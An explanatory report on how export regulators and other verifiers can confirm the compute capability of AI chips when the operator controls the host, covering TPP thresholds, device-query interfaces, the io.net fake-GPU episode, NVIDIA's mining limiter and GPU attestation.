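# Verifying the compute capability of AI chips when the operator controls the host

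## Capability thresholds and who controls which part of the machine

AI chips are processors for machine learning arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Some rules on these chips, especially US export controls, apply once a chip reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of computing performance or memory. Whoever applies such a rule has to establish what a given chip can do. This is fairly easy before a sale, because the maker has the design and a laboratory can test the chip. After the sale, the chip sits inside a machine that someone else runs, and an outsider can query the chip only through that machine.

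Suppose a US export official asks a data centre in Malaysia how much its chips can compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has made the answer legally important since November 2026 by tying a licence requirement to the computing power that foreign data centres supply to companies based in China and other restricted countries. To answer, a technician at the data centre runs a command, a program on the server passes the request to the chip, and the technician sends the resulting number to the official as a log file or a screenshot. The data centre's staff installed every program along that path except the one inside the chip, and they could have replaced any of them. The official cannot tell from the log file whether they did. Exporters also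 depend on the data centre for information about its customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, and a data centre that cannot or will not supply enough information counts as a red flag.

The data centre in this example is the operator, the party that runs the machine holding the chip. An operator fully controls the machine's software and usually has physical access to its hardware. The official is the verifier, the outside party that wants to confirm a claim about the chip. A chip vendor, an auditor or a paying customer can also be the verifier.

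### GPU, host, driver and firmware

Most AI chips in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit machine learning because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU sits on a board with its own memory, and the board connects to a server, called the host. The host has an ordinary processor, an operating system, a driver through which programs on the host reach the GPU, and often a hypervisor, which is software that divides the server among several tenants.

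The operator can alter any part of the host. Data centres routinely choose, install and configure their own operating systems. The chip's vendor supplies the driver, but it runs on the operator's processor, so the vendor has little means of stopping the operator from changing it. NVIDIA, which designs the most widely used AI chips, publishes the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. The operator can also leave the driver unchanged and put a small program between it and whoever is querying it to edit the driver's answers.

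Firmware, the vendor's software on the GPU or its board, is harder to change. It starts the chip, manages its clock and power, and handles requests from the driver. The vendor signs each release with a secret key, and the chip normally will not run a release without a valid signature. The operator does not have the key, so it can install only what the vendor has signed, which may include old releases with known flaws. The operator can also use any settings the firmware offers, such as a lower power limit. The layer below the firmware is the silicon, which the vendor and its manufacturer fix at the factory. Vendors often sell one chip design as several products by permanently switching off some of its compute units.

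Control divides roughly at the connector between the GPU board and the server. Even if the firmware produces a correct answer, that answer passes through the host and the operator's network before it reaches the verifier.

### The US measure of computing performance

American export law expresses computing performance as total processing performance, or TPP. The definition belongs to entry 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted it in February 2025:

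TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. Data sheets conventionally count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved, commonly 16 or 8 bits. TPP is summed over all processing units on the chip, and if the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting value is used. Many AI chips can also skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern, which roughly doubles their advertised speed. TPP excludes that gain because it is calculated from the "dense" figure, the speed for arrays without the pattern.

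Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the most important threshold, with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

For example, the large-server version of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length: 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. At 8 bits the peak rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. Using the larger figure that NVIDIA advertises for arrays with the zero pattern, about 1,979 trillion, gives about 31,700, twice the correct value.

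Press coverage of the November 2026 rule offers a rough check on the figure of 15,824 TPP per chip. The rule sets an aggregate threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. TechCrunch equated this with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip. At 15,824 TPP per chip, the threshold would equal about 758 chips.

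The entry classifies processors by two quantities, TPP and performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced, non-planar transistors. Without it, a maker could split one powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800. The February 2025 text combines the two quantities as follows.

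| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, under 5.92 |

The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced separate paragraphs for the strongest chips and for a band below them. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7 and falls under paragraph a.2. With 500 square millimetres, its density is 4.0 and it falls under b.2. With 800, its density is 2.5 and neither paragraph applies. No program running on a chip can measure the area of its silicon, so software tests cannot fully determine its classification. They also cannot establish whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If the maker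 did neither, the entry's notes exempt the chip from both paragraphs when its TPP is under 4,800.

Paragraph c of the same entry also controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that makers package together with AI processors. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips from the United States to China or Macau, where BIS had previously presumed denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet a list of further conditions. The rule's examples are NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. DRAM is a chip's working memory, and its bandwidth is the rate at which data move between it and the processor. The total includes memory inside the chip's package and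 beside it, but not remote memory whose traffic the exporter already reports as interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the chip's links to other devices. Limiting memory bandwidth as well as TPP makes sense because a chip running a large language model must fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly to generate text, and if its arithmetic is fast but its memory is slow, it spends much of that time waiting.

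TPP is hard to verify mainly because its definition uses a chip's theoretical peak, which is the number of multiply units on the chip times the operations each can complete in a clock cycle times the clock rate. This assumes that every unit has work in every cycle. Real programs wait for data, and a chip under full load often has to slow its clock to stay within its power limit, so a timed test run always measures less than the legal number, which is calculated from the chip's design.

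### What a verifier may want to confirm

"What can this chip do?" is really several questions, and a method that answers one may be useless for another.

| Claim | Example | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This is an H100. | An auditor with an inventory list |
| Capability, at least | It can do 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second or more. | A cloud customer |
| Capability, at most | Its TPP is under 4,800. | An export regulator |
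| Number | The building holds 700 such chips and no others. | A regulator with an aggregate threshold |
| Location | The chips are in Malaysia. | The exporter or the regulator |
| Use | Nobody is training a model on them for a restricted customer. | The regulator, or a party to a treaty on AI |

A lower-bound claim is that a device can do at least a stated amount. Someone renting an H100 by the hour wants this kind of claim, because they might pay for a fast chip and get a slow one, or a share of one. An upper-bound claim is that a device can do no more than a stated amount. An export regulator often needs this kind, because a chip is exempt from a control only if its performance stays below the threshold.

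If the chip itself did all the work during the test, the measured rate r cannot exceed the chip's theoretical peak P. A measured rate of c or more therefore shows that P is at least c, but a lower rate does not show that P is below c, because a chip can always run below its peak. For example, an H100 whose operator caps the clock at 30 per cent of its normal rate completes at most about 297 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 gives an apparent TPP of about 4,750, just under the threshold. The H100's legal TPP is still about 15,800, and the operator can lift the cap once the verifier has gone.

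Regulators collect their upper bounds on a chip's capability before the operator receives it. Under the January 2026 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent laboratory in the United States must review every shipment and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. The laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the deal. The rule prescribes no test method. A laboratory that only ran programs on the chips would face the same gap between measured and theoretical speed as a remote verifier, so it presumably has to work from design documents as well. Unlike a remote verifier, it has custody of the hardware and a host that the operator has never touched.

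Chip factories use a cruder upper bound. Under the February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a until it has evidence to the contrary. Acceptable evidence includes a data sheet from an approved chip designer or a transistor count below 30 billion for the finished package. The factory can estimate this count by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of its production process. The estimate may be far too high, but if it is below 30 billion, the true count is too. The text expressly bars the factory from relying on the end user's word alone. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed these ways to rebut the presumption for designers in certain countries.

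Identifying the chip's model is a useful shortcut, because a verifier who knows that a chip is a genuine, unaltered H100 can read its peak performance from the data sheet and so has both an upper and a lower bound. The weak point is then the identification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes on-site inspections that compare serial numbers with BIS records. It also recounts a 2026 indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. This is a lower-bound test, so export regulators, like cloud customers, sometimes need evidence that the hardware is at least as capable as the chip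 named on its label.

Checking claims about how many chips an operator has depends on coverage, the share of those chips that a check reaches. A perfect test of 700 chips gives no information about 300 more in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) builds its whole scheme around this gap. It separates checking the computing that a party declares from searching for computing that it does not declare, and it divides the search into accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for hidden ones. Only the search for hidden data centres can find a chip that nobody ever presented, and testing known chips does not help with that search.

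A chip's location and use are separate from its computing capability. Its TPP stays the same when someone moves it across a border, and the same H100 can recommend films or train a language model.

### Operators of three strengths

How much any answer is worth depends on what the operator is able and willing to do to the machine.

The settings-level operator changes only what the vendor's tools allow. Such an operator can lower the clock speed or power limit, divide a GPU so that each tenant sees only a fraction of it, or leave some machines off during a check. The host software is genuine, and the numbers it returns correctly describe the machine as configured. A verifier can catch much of this by asking for the settings along with the results.

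The software-level operator alters the host's software. This operator can make the driver report any model name and memory size, record a valid response and replay it later, or forward a challenge to a different GPU that responds in place of the one being tested. Requesting more values no longer helps, because they all pass through the same altered software. If the vendor has built the chip well, however, this operator cannot run unsigned firmware or read a secret key held inside the GPU. Remote verification must therefore rely on those two limits or on the physical speed of the hardware.

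The hardware-level operator also opens the machine, and may move a board to another server, attach instruments to the wires between the GPU and its host or memory, swap components, or try to extract a key from the silicon. The skill and money needed vary enormously, from work done at a bench with cheap tools to work that requires a laboratory able to take a chip apart layer by layer. Each operator can also do everything the weaker ones can.

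This ordering ranks control over the chip's responses, but it poorly predicts who will commit fraud undetected. If the prosecutors are right, using replica servers with stickers required physical access but no programming.

Researchers emphasize different operators when they consider what a check must withstand. Avellar and Grunewald write about export enforcement over roughly the next year, and they consider a method worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined party could still get round it. Baker and colleagues write about treaties between rival powers and want methods that hold against states determined to conceal violations. They expect such states to be able to circumvent methods built into chips, and those that use devices attached to chips, until there is substantial further research and engineering. Each standard is reasonable for its purpose, because a check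 that stops a reseller with a warehouse may take a government with a chip laboratory only a few weeks to defeat.

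## What device-query interfaces report, and where the numbers come from

The technician in the Malaysian example would probably run `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's standard command for listing GPUs. It relies on a device-query interface, a set of software calls that return a chip's properties. Programs routinely use these calls to divide their work according to the number of compute units on the chip and to check how much memory it has before loading a model. Vendors built these interfaces for software that cooperates with the machine's owner, and the calls have no protection against an owner who wants to falsify the results.

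### The calls and their fields

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. One of its calls, `cudaGetDeviceProperties`, returns a structure with more than 90 fields, which NVIDIA's *cudaDeviceProp Struct Reference* lists. Most concern programming details such as maximum image sizes. A verifier would look mainly at these:

- `multiProcessorCount` is the number of multiprocessors, blocks of arithmetic units that share some fast memory. An H100 has more than a hundred.
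- `totalGlobalMem` is the size of the GPU's memory in bytes.
- `memoryBusWidth` is the number of bits that can travel between the chip and its memory at once.
- `major` and `minor` together form the "compute capability", which despite its name is a version number for the chip's architecture. It is 9.0 for an H100, and a slower chip of the same generation can have the same number.

The structure no longer contains a clock speed. An earlier edition of the same reference listed `clockRate`, but according to the *CUDA Toolkit 13.0* release notes, NVIDIA removed it along with `memoryClockRate` and six other fields. A program can still obtain both clock speeds through `cudaDeviceGetAttribute`, which returns one property at a time. The same call can return the ratio between a chip's speeds for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. This ratio is the closest these properties come to a performance figure, but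 it doesn't give either speed.

NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, is intended for administrators, and `nvidia-smi` is built on it. It returns a GPU's current and maximum clocks, its total, used and free memory, and its power limit. Some of these values change from moment to moment. An idle H100 may have a current clock of a few hundred megahertz, well below its maximum, so anyone reading a log needs to know which clock it contains.

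The industry consortium Khronos maintains OpenCL, an open standard for programming processors from many vendors. The definitions for OpenCL's `clGetDeviceInfo` call are loose enough to fit very different hardware. For example, a compute unit is whatever part of the device executes one work-group, a batch of related calculations. Khronos also lets implementers decide what "maximum clock frequency" means. If parts of the chip run at different clocks, the driver may return any of them, and if the clock varies with power or temperature, it may return any valid frequency. Before version 2.2, the value had to be the maximum configured clock.

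Another OpenCL field gives the largest block of memory that a program may request at once. The standard requires this value to be at least 1 gigabyte for any full-sized GPU, so a driver could report 1 gigabyte for an 80-gigabyte chip and still comply. A verifier can therefore learn little from this field about a chip's total memory.

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in data-centre GPUs, modelled its HIP platform closely on CUDA. AMD's *hipDeviceProp_t Struct Reference* lists many of the same field names, and an older edition defines `clockRate` as the multiprocessors' maximum clock frequency in kilohertz.

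| Quantity | CUDA | NVML | OpenCL | AMD HIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | `multiProcessorCount` | number of cores | `CL_DEVICE_MAX_COMPUTE_UNITS` | `multiProcessorCount` |
| Clock | separate attribute call | current and maximum | `CL_DEVICE_MAX_CLOCK_FREQUENCY` | `clockRate` |
| Memory size | `totalGlobalMem` | total, used, free | `CL_DEVICE_GLOBAL_MEM_SIZE` | `totalGlobalMem` |
| Largest single allocation | none | none | `CL_DEVICE_MAX_MEM_ALLOC_SIZE` | none |
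| Peak operations per second | none | none | none | none |

### The path of a query

NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* divides the company's GPU programming software into two parts, the CUDA Toolkit and the driver. A request for the number of multiprocessors on an H100 passes through both.

1. The program calls `cudaGetDeviceProperties` in the CUDA runtime library, an ordinary file on the host.
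2. The runtime library passes the request to the driver's own library, another file on the host. This library may already hold the answer in the host's memory from an earlier request, in which case the GPU plays no part.
3. Otherwise, the library calls the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel.
4. The kernel driver contacts the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its expansion boards. On recent GPUs it sends many requests to a small processor on the chip that runs NVIDIA's signed firmware.
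5. The firmware works out the count from the chip's fuses, tiny links that the factory sets permanently to record which units are active.

The number then returns by the same route. The fuses matter because the full H100 design has 144 multiprocessors, and no H100 product uses all of them. According to NVIDIA (2022), 132 are active in the large-server version and 114 in the PCIe card version.

Other values come from elsewhere in the hardware. The table shows the usual sources. NVIDIA doesn't publish its firmware's source code, so outsiders know less about the steps inside the GPU than about those on the host.

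| Value | Where it originates | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessor count | Fuses on the chip | Counts the active units |
| Compute capability | Identification register on the chip | Converts it to a version such as 9.0 |
| Model name | Identification numbers of chip and board | Looks up the name in a list |
| Memory size | Memory controllers, configured at start-up | Subtracts what the system keeps for itself |
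| Memory bus width | Active memory controllers | Adds up their widths |
| Maximum clock | Tables in flash memory on the board | Applies any limits in force |
| Current clock | Clock circuits on the chip | Reads it at the time of the request |

The University of New England's *APM deviceQuery* page reproduces the output of `deviceQuery`, a sample program that NVIDIA distributes, run on an H100 on an expansion card. The output lists 114 multiprocessors, a 5,120-bit memory bus and 85,021,163,520 bytes of memory. That is about 1 per cent less than 80 gigabytes, counting a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, presumably because the driver and firmware reserve the rest. Even unaltered software reports some numbers that do not come from the chip. The output lists 14,592 "CUDA cores", but the CUDA structure has no field for cores, so the program multiplies the 114 multiprocessors by 128 cores each, a figure it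 looks up in its own source code.

None of these calls returns a signature. Once the value has left the GPU, a software-level operator can change it in the kernel driver, in either library or in the program that prints it. The calls also do not accept a nonce (a fresh random number that would tie the answer to one request), so a log from last year can pass for today's. NVIDIA's signature on the firmware does not help, because it covers the firmware but not its replies. Some data-centre GPUs can produce signed reports through a separate interface.

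Counters kept on the GPU itself have the same weakness. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress them. They give this as a reason for timing computations instead.

### Deriving peak performance

Since no field contains TPP or the peak rate behind it, a verifier has to calculate them:

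P = N × k × f

P is the peak rate in operations per second, N the number of multiprocessors, k the number of operations each multiprocessor completes per clock cycle, and f the clock rate. The TPP is P, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. The query returns N and at least one possible value for f, but not k.

For an H100, k comes from NVIDIA's published architecture tables. The previous generation, the A100, has 108 multiprocessors and a peak of 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, according to NVIDIA. Zhang, in *H100 white paper*, lists its clock as 1.41 GHz. Dividing 312 trillion by 108 and by 1.41 billion gives almost exactly 2,048 operations per multiprocessor per cycle. NVIDIA puts the H100's rate at twice that, or 4,096. For the large-server H100 the calculation is therefore:

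132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

This matches the data-sheet rate behind the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists two clocks for this version of the chip, 1.83 GHz for low-precision work and 1.98 GHz for high-precision work. NVIDIA's data sheet fits both. Its figure of 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second corresponds to 1.98 GHz, because each of the 132 multiprocessors has 128 cores that complete a multiplication and an addition per cycle, and 132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98 billion is about 67 trillion. Its 16-bit figure, halved to remove the gain from skipping zeros, corresponds to 1.83 GHz. A verifier who took 1.98 GHz as the maximum clock and applied it to 16-bit work would get a TPP of about 17,100, which is 8 per cent too high.

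The expansion-card version shows a smaller discrepancy. The maximum clock in the University of New England's output is 1.65 GHz, which gives about 770 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 756 trillion in the data sheet. Such errors don't matter for any H100, because its TPP is far above the main threshold of 4,800. They could matter for a chip designed to stay just below that threshold. An 8 per cent overestimate would raise a true TPP of 4,700 to nearly 5,100.

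Memory bandwidth, for which the January 2026 export rule also sets a limit, requires a similar calculation. The same output gives a memory clock of 1,593 MHz and a bus width of 5,120 bits, or 640 bytes. This type of memory transfers data twice per clock cycle, so the bandwidth is 2 × 1,593 million × 640, or about 2,040 gigabytes per second. This agrees with the data sheet's figure of 2 terabytes per second. Here too, one factor, the 2, comes from knowledge of the hardware and not from the query.

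Comparing compute units across vendors is riskier still. An OpenCL listing in the FreeBSD operating system's bug tracker shows an Intel graphics processor, of the kind built into desktop chips, with 24 compute units, nearly a fifth as many as an H100 has. Each Intel unit has only eight lanes for 32-bit arithmetic, while an H100 multiprocessor has 128, so all 24 together have as many lanes as one and a half H100 multiprocessors. AMD's compute units differ again. AMD added its own OpenCL query for the number of arithmetic blocks in each one, which suggests that programmers need more than the count of compute units.

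### Why honest answers differ from the silicon

Reported values can also differ from those of the physical chip because the operator has divided or limited the chip for legitimate commercial reasons. Cloud companies do this routinely, since few customers need a whole H100 around the clock.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one chip into up to seven isolated instances, each with its own multiprocessors and memory. The smallest instance on an 80-gigabyte H100 has 16 multiprocessors and about 10 gigabytes of memory. A program running inside it can detect only those resources, so the formula above would give a TPP of about 1,900, which is correct for the instance but only about an eighth of the chip's TPP.

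A cloud customer who checks only the multiprocessor count of a virtual GPU may overestimate what they are renting. A hypervisor may have several virtual machines take turns on the same chip, and each then sees the full number of multiprocessors but can use them only part of the time. Monfared and colleagues observe that virtualization also hides low-level readings from users inside the virtual machine, which makes it hard to attribute a chip's use to a particular tenant.

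Containers are isolated packages of programs that share one operating system. A program in a container can usually detect only the GPUs that an administrator has assigned to that container. Some container managers also enforce memory quotas. They intercept the query and return the quota as the total memory, so that programs do not try to use more than their share. OpenCL has a call that divides a device into sub-devices, and a query can then return information about one of them.

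Power and clock caps lower a chip's speed without changing its multiprocessor count. NVIDIA's data sheet describes the H100's maximum power of 700 watts as configurable, and operators lower it to save electricity or stay within their cooling capacity. Whether the verifier can see the cap depends on which clock field it reads.

All of this is ordinary practice, and tenants often know about it. Host software therefore routinely presents programs with a device that differs from the physical one. Querying the partition and power settings as well helps only against an operator who does no more than change settings.

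### False GPU listings on io.net

io.net rents out computing power from GPUs that independent owners connect to its network. It had promised those owners rewards, which many expected to include a new cryptocurrency token, so owners could gain by reporting more GPUs than they had. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the company's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, who described a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect in April 2024.

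The network had recently shown more than half a million nodes, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. After running tests, io.net put the number of verified nodes at 120,000, but attackers had gamed that figure too. Shadid's final count was around 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and suitable for clustering. Some of the other 108,000 may have been real GPUs that were inactive or unsuitable for clustering.

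The company blocked suspect devices, issued security patches and required suppliers to restart and update their software. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. Some of the lost connections belonged to honest suppliers who had not yet updated. The news aggregator CryptoRank gives the lower figure as 100,000, but ABMedia's is closer to Shadid's final count. CryptoRank also says that io.net had introduced a proof-of-work check to identify counterfeit GPUs. The check makes a device solve a computational puzzle, so io.net no longer relied only on how devices described themselves.

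The counts come from io.net itself, and critics had questioned its GPU numbers before Shadid published his explanation. Protos notes that others found the figures hard to verify independently. It also reports that some people sold virtualized GPUs to would-be claimants, while others used leaked user IDs to make fake nodes appear in io.net's public listing. The second method exploited a flaw in the marketplace's own systems and may not have involved a device query. None of these accounts gives the number of fakes produced by each method.

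Even so, the company's own account weakens the case for any scheme that counts chips by querying their hosts. Participants falsified hardware in bulk once a reward depended on it, and the first round of tests still produced a total ten times too high. Someone evading export controls would instead want to appear to have fewer or weaker chips, and could leave some disconnected.

### NVIDIA's hash-rate limiter

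In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. NVIDIA responded by limiting how fast one new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum, then a popular currency to mine on graphics cards. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's drivers would halve its Ethereum hash rate, the speed at which it performs the repeated calculations that mining requires.

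Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* recounts that NVIDIA told journalists the limiter was "not just a driver thing", because it relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the board's start-up firmware. The card also checked that its driver had NVIDIA's signature, so miners could not simply write their own version without the limit.

In March 2021 NVIDIA distributed a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's early-access programme for Windows. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, installed it and found that their RTX 3060 cards mined at full speed. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo as saying that the driver "inadvertently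 included code used for internal development" that removed the mining limiter in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver.

By then, as Smith points out, withdrawing the driver could achieve little. It had a valid signature, so the cards accepted it, and it had no expiry date. Anyone with a copy could keep using it and pass it on. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some of the driver's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the host.

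The signature proved that the driver came from NVIDIA, but it could not prove that the driver contained the limiter. If an export rule relied on a similar limit, every driver and firmware release that the chip accepts, including old ones, would have to enforce it. A single faulty release would let an operator escape the limit permanently. A chip that refuses outdated software would reduce this risk, but only if the operator had to install the replacement.

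Device queries would have done little to distinguish a limited RTX 3060 from an unlimited one. The limiter slowed one kind of work without changing the number of multiprocessors, and the properties structure has no field for hash rate. The two German sites discovered the change by running that work and measuring its speed.

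## What a signed attestation report proves about a chip

A software-level operator can rewrite anything a device query returns, because nothing ties the answer to the chip. An attestation is a statement about a device's identity and firmware, tied to the chip by a signature made with a private key held inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make new ones. As long as the private key stays in the chip, the operator can deliver or withhold the signed statement but cannot edit it without invalidating the signature.

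NVIDIA says GPU attestation is meant to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The official in the Malaysian example wants to know instead how much the chip can compute. Much of the public detail on how the scheme works comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. Their paper *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the scheme on an H100 by adding logging to the driver's open parts and extracting the reports and certificates that passed through it.

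### The exchange between verifier and GPU

Suppose the official asks for a report from one H100.

1. The official's computer generates a nonce of 32 random bytes and sends it to the data centre. The report must contain this number.
2. A program on the host hands the nonce to NVML, which passes it through the driver to the GPU. The driver and the GPU follow an industry standard for exchanging certificates and signed measurements, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025).
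3. The GPU fills 64 records with measurements. A measurement is mainly a hash, a short number computed from a piece of firmware or a configuration, which changes if anyone alters the original. A further block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the board. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The official's software checks who vouches for that key. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses, and this key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Five certificates lead from there to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. An altered driver could supply a false root, so the software discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.
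5. The software asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates. The request has its own nonce, so nobody can replay an old "good" answer.
6. The software downloads NVIDIA's signed reference measurements for the reported driver and VBIOS versions and compares them with the GPU's.
7. The official can run steps 4 to 6 on a computer of their own or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The service returns a signed token, which NVIDIA divides into one overall result and a separate set of claims for each device.

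| Step | An operator who controls the driver can | The same operator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Ignore it | Answer with an old report |
| Request to the GPU | Refuse it, delay it or relay it to another GPU | Produce a signature without some genuine GPU |
| Measurements | Discard the report | Change a record and keep the signature valid |
| Certificate chain | Send false certificates, which then fail | Build a chain that ends at NVIDIA's root |
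| Revocation check | Block it, if it crosses the operator's network | Forge a "good" reply |
| Reference measurements | Run an old signed release and match its references | Make altered firmware match |
| Token | Withhold it | Change a claim |

The steps protect the official only if the operator doesn't control the checking. NVIDIA's command-line tool can verify a GPU on the machine that contains it, but an operator can fake the tool's printed "success" as easily as the output of `nvidia-smi`. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool that can save the evidence to a file to be verified separately. The official should ask for that file, or for a token whose signature they can check themselves.

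The sample GPU certificates in Intel (2026), a guide to Intel's own attestation service, expire on 31 December 9999. With expiry dates this distant, NVIDIA can retire a stolen key only by revoking its certificate, so the official should not skip the fifth step. The official must also set a minimum firmware version, because an old release with a known flaw still matches its own reference measurements, and the token then shows a success along with the old version number.

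A failed or missing report is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security model does not cover denial of service, which an operator can carry out at will. A report can also fail without any wrongdoing. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the process finishes, and Google Cloud lists a known fault in which one measurement fails to match until the customer fully stops and restarts the virtual machine. An operator hiding a violation can blame faults like these, so a rule that relied on attestation would need a deadline after which a missing report counts as a violation.

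### The claims in the token

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in three versions of the token. Version 3 has 31 claims for each GPU, and most of them record whether a step of the verification succeeded. These matter most to a verifier:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | The GPU's hardware model |
| `ueid` | An identifier unique to the device |
| `oemid` | An identifier for the firmware's manufacturer |
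| `secboot` | Whether secure boot, which admits only signed firmware, is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging facilities are on |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the references |
| Version fields | The driver and VBIOS versions |
| Nonce and certificate fields | Whether the nonce matches, and whether each certificate is valid and unrevoked |

No version of the signed token has a claim for the number of compute units, clock speed, memory size or peak rate of operations. The token includes none of the factors needed to calculate total processing performance (TPP), although an unsigned device query returns most of them.

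The report omits the number of active multiprocessors, but a GPU could probably include it as a raw value. One of NVIDIA's network cards already reports a raw value of this kind. *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists a 32-bit value for the status of the card's debug tokens, along with a hash of its hardware configuration. If a GPU reported its multiprocessor count this way, the official would have a signed figure for one factor of the calculation, but would still need NVIDIA's architecture tables for the operations per cycle.

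### From identity to capability

The signature shows that the GPU is genuine, and the token identifies its model. Without performance figures, a verifier has to look up that model's maximum performance.

The model name is weak evidence of which product a chip is, because it identifies the silicon design. Intel's sample tokens give the hardware model as "GB100", while Intel lists the supported products as the B100 and B200. NVIDIA's reference measurements for its Hopper drivers similarly have "GH100" in their names. Both versions of the H100 use the GH100 design, as do the H200 and the H20, a reduced product for the Chinese market.

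An official who knows only that a chip is a genuine GH100 cannot tell which side of the 4,800 TPP threshold it is on. The full GH100 design has 144 multiprocessors. At the higher of the H100's two clocks, its peak is 144 × 4,096 × 1.98 billion, or about 1,168 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 18,700. The H20, also a GH100, performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,370.

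An official can use the unique identifier to determine which product a chip is if NVIDIA keeps a record of which product each device became and shares it. The VBIOS version may also help, because vendors usually build VBIOS releases for particular boards, but the official still needs NVIDIA to disclose which release belongs to which product. In both cases, the classification depends on NVIDIA's records, and the signature links the chip to an entry in them.

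Once the official has identified a chip as the large-server H100, the upper bound on its compute capability is fairly secure. A clock cap can make the chip look weaker in a timed test, but it does not change the chip's identity key. For an export regulator, this is attestation's main advantage over timing. But the bound applies only to the chip that signed, and an operator who wants to understate its compute can relay the request to an H20.

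The same identification also gives a lower bound on the chip's theoretical peak performance, but a cloud customer usually cares about delivered performance. The token has no claim for a power cap or for the share of the chip that other tenants are using, so a customer renting one seventh of an H100 could still receive a report that passes every check.

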